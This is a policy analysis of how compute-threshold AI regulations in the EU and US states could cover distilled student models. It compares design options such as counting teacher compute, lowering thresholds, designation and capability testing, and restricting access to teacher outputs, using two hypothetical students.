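If lawmakers count the teacher's training compute toward the student's total, they can close most of the loophole for companies that distill their own large models. A small firm that buys a teacher's answers is much harder to cover, because it uses very little compute itself and may not know how much went into the teacher. Testing the finished model would deal with that case more directly, but it would bring back the disputes over test results that led lawmakers to use compute.

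### Two students to compare

Two hypothetical student models, adapted from the earlier examples, show how the designs differ. Both have 32 billion parameters and learn from the same teacher, which took 1.08 × 10^26 operations to train.

- **The owner's student:** The company that trained the teacher pretrains a student with 6.9 × 10^24 operations and then trains it on 8 billion tokens of the teacher's answers. The whole project, including the teacher, takes about 1.15 × 10^26 operations.
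- **The small firm's student:** A startup downloads an open model that another company pretrained with 6.9 × 10^24 operations. It buys the same 8 billion tokens of answers and trains the model on them. Its own training takes 4.6 × 10^21 operations and costs about $15,000. If the answers cost $10 per million tokens, the startup pays another $80,000 for them.

The finished models could be almost equally capable, and equally dangerous, even though the owner's project took 25,000 times as much computation as the startup's.

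| Design | Owner's student | Small firm's student |
|---|---|---|
| Cover every student of a teacher above the threshold | Covered | Covered |
| Lower the threshold tenfold for students | Covered in the EU but not in the American states | Not covered |
| Count everything the developer spent on the project | Covered | Not covered |
| Count only the final model's own training | Not covered | Not covered |
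| Let officials designate models individually | Covered if officials find it capable or influential enough | The same, but officials are less likely to notice it |
| Test models that pass a low compute filter | Depends on the results | Depends on the results, if the base model's compute counts |
| Restrict access to the teacher's answers | No effect | May stop the purchase, but adds no safety duties |

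### Covering every student of a large teacher

Pistillo and Villalobos suggest applying the duties to any student model whose teacher was above the threshold, however little computation the student itself took to train. New York's 2025 clause did this but exempted students that cost $5 million or less.

The best argument for this rule is that it covers students of hidden, or "incognito," teachers, which a company trains above the threshold and never releases. But the rule works only if officials find out about the teacher, which depends on how carefully they check compute reports and whether they look for unreleased models. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by the European Commission's research center, discusses the difficulty of verifying undeclared training runs.

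The EU's duties may also apply to the hidden teacher, as Andrš notes in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (2026). But duties for the teacher don't require anyone to assess the student, the model that customers use.

The rule's main drawback is that it could cover many models. There is no known count of students, so any figure is a rough guess. Kumar and Manning forecast how many models will be above the thresholds at the end of 2026. If each model in their median forecast had six students, as DeepSeek's R1 did, the rule would cover about 144 students in the American states and 462 in the EU.

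Students made by other firms could add many more. At the end of 2024, Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, listed more than 80,000 fine-tuned or modified versions of Meta's Llama models. Not all of these were distilled from a larger Llama, but they show how many models can come from a single open family.

The rule would also need to set a minimum amount of teacher data. The public web now contains so much text from frontier models that almost any new language model learns something from them. Without a minimum, a model might legally count as a student even if its developer had never deliberately used a teacher. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders use the phrase "in substantial part" for this purpose, but do not define it.

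The rule would cover both hypothetical students, but it would burden the startup far more than the teacher's owner. The owner already has staff who write safety documents for the teacher. The startup spent $95,000 on its model, so even $100,000 for compliance would more than double the cost. The startup might also be unable to tell whether the rule applied, since sellers of closed models rarely disclose training compute. A spending floor like New York's would spare the startup, but would also exempt every other student made as cheaply.

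### Lowering the threshold for students

Pistillo and Villalobos also propose lowering the threshold for distilled models by the same factor as distillation lowers the compute needed. They estimate that factor at ten, which would make the threshold 10^25 operations in the United States and 10^24 in the EU. They reason that a student would have crossed the ordinary threshold if its developer had reached the same capabilities without a teacher.

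This rule is easier to apply because a regulator only needs to know whether the developer used a teacher, not how much compute the teacher took. It would also cover fewer models. Kumar and Manning's median forecasts put about 53 models between 10^25 and 10^26 operations at the end of 2026, and the American version would add only the distilled ones.

The available count for the EU version is older and covers organizations instead of models. Pistillo and Villalobos found that fewer than 40 organizations had trained a model with more than 10^24 operations by the end of 2024, and fewer than 20 had trained one with more than 10^25. They concluded that regulators could manage the work. But they pointed out that many more developers could start using these techniques, since a team of six people had made Orca, one of the distilled models behind their tenfold estimate.

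The rule does poorly on the two hypothetical students. At 6.9 × 10^24 operations, the owner's student is below the lowered American threshold but above the European one. The startup's own training uses about 1/22,000 of the compute in today's American threshold, so it would remain far below the threshold even after dividing it by ten. In the EU, the startup would normally not count as the model's provider, because it added so little compute to the base model.

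A single divisor cannot work well for both a firm that pretrains its own student and a firm that starts from someone else's model, because distillation saves the first a modest share of the compute and the second nearly all of it. The lower threshold might also apply to almost every developer, because developers now use distillation in the later stages of training large models. A developer planning a run of 5 × 10^25 operations could then avoid the American duties only by using no teacher data.

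Pistillo and Villalobos also recommend counting fine-tuning toward a model's total compute only if it takes more than 15 percent of the original training compute, which conflicts with their rule for students of large teachers. The figure comes from a scaling law in which 14.4 percent more compute lowers a model's loss by 2 percent, roughly the smallest improvement researchers can reliably distinguish from random variation. The startup's training used about 0.07 percent as much compute as the base model's, so it would not count under this recommendation, but the finished model would be covered under the rule about large teachers. A law that adopted both would have to specify which one applies when a firm fine-tunes an open model on a teacher's answers.

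### Counting the whole project

Casper and colleagues would keep the threshold where it is and count more of the work. Five of their principles affect distilled models:

- **Count everything the project used.** This includes a teacher that the developer trained itself, as well as the computation for generating data.
- **Leave out open resources that already existed.** A developer that downloads a free model does not have to count the computation behind it.
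- **Leave out work that only reduces risks to society.** A teacher used only to find dangerous material in the training data would not count, but one that also made the student more capable would.
- **Accept reasonable estimates.** A firm that buys answers usually cannot know exactly how much computation the seller used.
- **Require itemized reports.** A separate entry for the teacher would show a regulator how much of the project's compute went into it.

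Under these principles, the owner's student would count as a project of 1.15 × 10^26 operations, which is above the American threshold. The startup's student would remain far below it, because the open base model is exempt and adding the computation the seller used to write the answers would only about double the startup's total, to 9.4 × 10^21 operations.

This result is reasonable if the aim is to stop large companies from hiding most of their compute in a teacher model. It also spares firms that could not afford to comply. But it does not cover the startup's model, even if that model turns out to be dangerous.

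A law based on these principles would have to define a "project." Suppose an owner makes six students from the same teacher and can divide the teacher's compute equally among them. Each student is then assigned 1.8 × 10^25 operations from the teacher, for a total of 2.5 × 10^25, and none of them counts as a frontier model under the American state laws. To prevent this, the law would have to count the teacher's full compute toward every student's total. It would also have to include teachers trained by affiliates, so that a company could not avoid the rule by moving the teacher into a subsidiary.

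Counting all of the teacher's training compute toward the student would also cover some weak models. If the owner distilled the teacher into a model small enough for a phone, that model would count as using more than 10^26 operations, even though very small students often learn little from very strong teachers. The law could let developers show that a student is not dangerous, as the EU already does for models above its threshold.

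The Frontier Model Forum's *Measuring Training Compute* recommends a much narrower count, which would add together the compute of separately trained models only if the developer joined them and trained the result further. A teacher and its student normally remain separate, so the owner's student would count as only 6.9 × 10^24 operations. The Forum would also leave out discarded versions of a model, because information from them does not explicitly become part of the final model. That reasoning does not apply to a teacher, whose answers are part of the student's training data.

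The Forum also recommends that when several variants of one foundation model exceed a threshold, the developer should have to report only the best one every six months. A student made by pruning its teacher would probably be a weaker variant of it and might never be reported. The Forum argues that reporting on every variant would be very expensive and add little information. That is fair when the variants are similar, but a pruned student may be much cheaper to run, so more people can use or misuse it.

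The argument for counting only pretraining compute was stronger a few years ago. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, pretraining made up 90 to 99 percent of total training compute when the EU drafted the AI Act, so regulators could leave out the rest and still count most of the compute. Developers now rely heavily on distillation, synthetic data and training for reasoning, which can also use a lot of compute.

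Current EU rules fall between these two positions because they count private synthetic data but not the teacher model's training. Casper and colleagues would exempt only resources from other parties, which would also end the EU's exemption for data that a company generates and then publishes.

The EU also considered adding up compute across companies. A draft from the European Commission (2025) would have made a firm responsible for a modified model if the original training and the modification together took more than 10^25 operations and the firm could reasonably be expected to know the original figure. The Commission reasoned that otherwise nobody would have assessed the finished model's systemic risks. The rule would have closed the gap described earlier, in which two companies together cross the threshold but neither does alone. The final guidelines dropped it. The rule would not have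 covered the startup's student, since the base model and the startup's training together took less than 10^25 operations.

The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, might accidentally narrow which compute it counts. It includes compute from the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and any other "substantial modification." But it defines that term as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as a new feature, not a change to the model itself. A company could therefore argue that pruning a teacher is not a substantial modification, so the teacher's compute does not count toward the pruned student's total.

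### Should cost and compute tests use "and" or "or"?

A law with both a compute threshold and a cost threshold has to specify whether a model must cross both or only one. California's vetoed SB 1047 required both. The threshold that is harder to reach determines which models are covered if a model must cross both, and the easier one does if crossing either is enough.

The price of computing determines which threshold is higher. The table converts $100 million into operations at several prices, using the chip efficiency of DeepSeek-V3's training run. The first two prices are from the fall of 2026, and the other two show what would happen if prices kept falling.

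| Price of an H100-hour | Operations that $100 million buys | Smallest run covered with "and" | Smallest run covered with "or" |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3.92 | 3.0 × 10^25 | 10^26 | 3.0 × 10^25 |
| $2.74 | 4.3 × 10^25 | 10^26 | 4.3 × 10^25 |
| $1.18 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| $0.59 | 2.0 × 10^26 | 2.0 × 10^26 | 10^26 |

At $0.59 an hour, a run of 10^26 operations would cost about $50 million, so a law that joined its compute and spending thresholds with "and" would no longer cover it. If prices fell by 30 percent a year from $2.74, they would reach $1.18 in a little over two years, and the exemption would grow from then on without any vote by legislators.

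If a law covered models that met either the compute threshold or the cost threshold, the compute threshold would still apply however cheap chips became. But the cost threshold would cover more models today, including some trained with less than a third of 10^26 operations. Legislators who don't want that could raise the cost threshold to perhaps $400 million, so that it applies only to unusually expensive projects.

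Whether a law joins its compute and cost thresholds with "or" or "and" matters for distillation when a developer buys the teacher model's answers. Suppose a company pays $120 million for a closed model's answers and trains a student on them with 10^24 operations. If the cost test includes purchased data, a law with "or" covers the student, but a law with "and" does not. "Or" therefore closes the loophole better, though it makes no difference to the startup, which is far below both thresholds.

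Neither word closes the loophole if the law counts only the student's own training. The student model trained by the teacher's owner cost about $23 million to pretrain, with compute priced at $3.92 an hour, so it falls below both thresholds unless the teacher's training is counted too.

### Designation and capability tests

The EU can impose its strictest duties on a model below 10^25 operations by designating it as a model with systemic risk. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. The Commission must find, using criteria in an annex to the AI Act, that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

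Several of these criteria, including results on capability tests, the kinds of input and output the model handles, and its number of users, do not depend on how the developer trained the model. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the European market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. A distilled model could easily reach that number if a large company put it in a popular product.

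The duties begin when the European Commission informs the provider of its decision. According to the Commission's guidelines, a provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it gives new reasons. The Commission has been able to designate models since August 2025, but it is not known to have designated a distilled model.

The powers to enforce these duties are newer. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their market access, and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider with less than €500 million in turnover, even a lab with no sales, can therefore be fined up to €15 million.

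Designation could in principle cover both hypothetical students, because it depends on what a model can do and how widely people use it. But officials have to notice the model first. They would probably notice the owner's student because of its customers, while the startup's could spread unnoticed. If the startup published the parameters, officials could designate the model later but could not recall the copies people had already downloaded.

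A student may also fall short of the legal standard even if it is dangerous. The Commission compares models with the most advanced ones available at the time, so the standard rises as those models improve. A student that matches last year's best model might not qualify this year, though it could do just as much harm. The Commission could still designate the model because of its reach, but someone can use a model to help commit a serious crime even if it has few users.

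A more systematic approach is to set a low compute threshold and test every model above it. Even the Frontier Model Forum, which prefers a narrow count, suggests that compute could be one of several triggers for evaluating capabilities directly. The industry could afford this if the threshold were 10^25 operations. Kumar and Manning's medians imply about 32 new models above that level in 2026. The Future Society estimated that internal and external evaluations would cost €621,000 per model, so testing them all would cost about €20 million.

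But a filter at 10^25 FLOP would miss both student models. A filter at 10^24 FLOP would include the owner's student, and also the startup's if the law counted the compute used to pretrain its base model. The full evaluation would cost several times what the startup spent on its model, so the government might have to pay for it or start with a cheaper test.

Regulators could adapt a method from Epoch AI to decide which distilled models to test more thoroughly. To find undisclosed models trained with more than 10^25 operations, Epoch AI searched public leaderboards for models that scored at least as well as the weakest models known to be above that level, such as the original GPT-4. A similar search would find capable distilled models no matter who made them or how little computation they used. It would need several different tests, because a distilled model can match its teacher in math and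 be much worse at everything else. It would also miss models that nobody had released or submitted to a leaderboard.

Ansari discusses a broader alternative proposed by Watson, a weighted framework that includes other sources of capability alongside compute. Such a framework could count distillation directly. But someone would have to choose the weights, and a developer just above the threshold would have good reason to dispute them.

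### Who can change the thresholds?

If distillation improves, a threshold that works today may soon be too high. The laws and bills differ in who can change it:

| Law or bill | Who can change the compute threshold | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The European Commission, through a delegated act | Up or down |
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed) | The state's Government Operations Agency, from 2027 | Up or down |
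| California's SB 53 | Only the legislature, though a state agency must recommend updates every year | Up or down |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Up only |

The Commission can also add benchmarks and other indicators to the test for systemic risk. It could use these to write a specific rule for capable distilled models without lowering the compute threshold for all other models.

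The FRONTIER Act is much more restrictive about changes to its thresholds. The Under Secretary would have to review the compute, revenue and spending thresholds at least every two years, but could only raise them. A change would take effect at least 180 days after publication and would not apply to earlier obligations.

The bill's criteria for these reviews fit poorly with that limit. The thresholds are supposed to account for improvements in algorithms, cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, and exclude the rest. But better algorithms are usually a reason to lower a compute threshold. After the 7.5-fold gain that Mertens and colleagues measured, a model that once needed 10^26 operations would need only about 1.3 × 10^25. The Under Secretary could conclude that such models were dangerous but would have no power to lower the threshold to cover them.

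One advantage of the restriction is that companies can be sure an agency will not suddenly extend the duties to smaller firms. Another is that Congress keeps the decision to expand the law. There is also a practical reason to expect increases. Epoch AI concluded that any law with a compute threshold would have to raise it over time or "cope with a large number of qualifying models."

But a threshold that can only rise makes the distillation loophole larger, because each increase lets companies train stronger teachers and students without any duties. Congress could keep most of the predictability by limiting how far the agency may lower a threshold in one review, or by letting it lower the threshold only for students. Either change would do more to cover the owner's student than the startup's, because no realistic compute threshold would be low enough to cover a training run of 4.6 × 10^21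 operations.

### Restricting access to the teacher's answers

Governments and AI companies have paid more attention to distillation that the teacher model's owner did not authorize. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) calls this adversarial distillation, as opposed to authorized distillation.

On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) found that distillation is common and not itself illegal, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers' use of it to build competing models. No known measure since the accusation imposes safety duties for distilled models.

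A company that sells access to a teacher model can make distillation harder by limiting how many answers each customer gets, looking for accounts that ask suspiciously systematic questions, and withholding token probabilities. It can also show customers a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text, which leaves less material for training a student model.

None of this is fully reliable. Ansari notes that checking customers' identities is easier for training, where a cloud company rents many chips to a few large customers, than for inference, where software may send huge numbers of small requests. A distiller can also spread its questions across many accounts, and the owner of an open model has no comparable control over who uses it.

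These measures serve commercial and security aims. They protect the teacher's owner from competitors and may slow foreign rivals, but they do not require anyone to test a student, publish a safety framework or report an incident. They do not affect the owner's student, because the company is entitled to use its own teacher. The startup might lose access to the answers if the seller's terms forbid distillation. If it already has the answers, the seller can close its account or sue, but the student still exists and no safety duties apply to it. If the seller allowed the purchase, the measures have no effect.

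A law could require sellers to tell customers whether a model took more than 10^26 operations to train, without having to reveal the exact figure. A startup distilling the model would then know whether its teacher was above the threshold, which would remove one of the main practical objections to covering every student of a large teacher. The seller could also share its safety test results for the teacher, so the startup would know which dangerous abilities to look for in its student.
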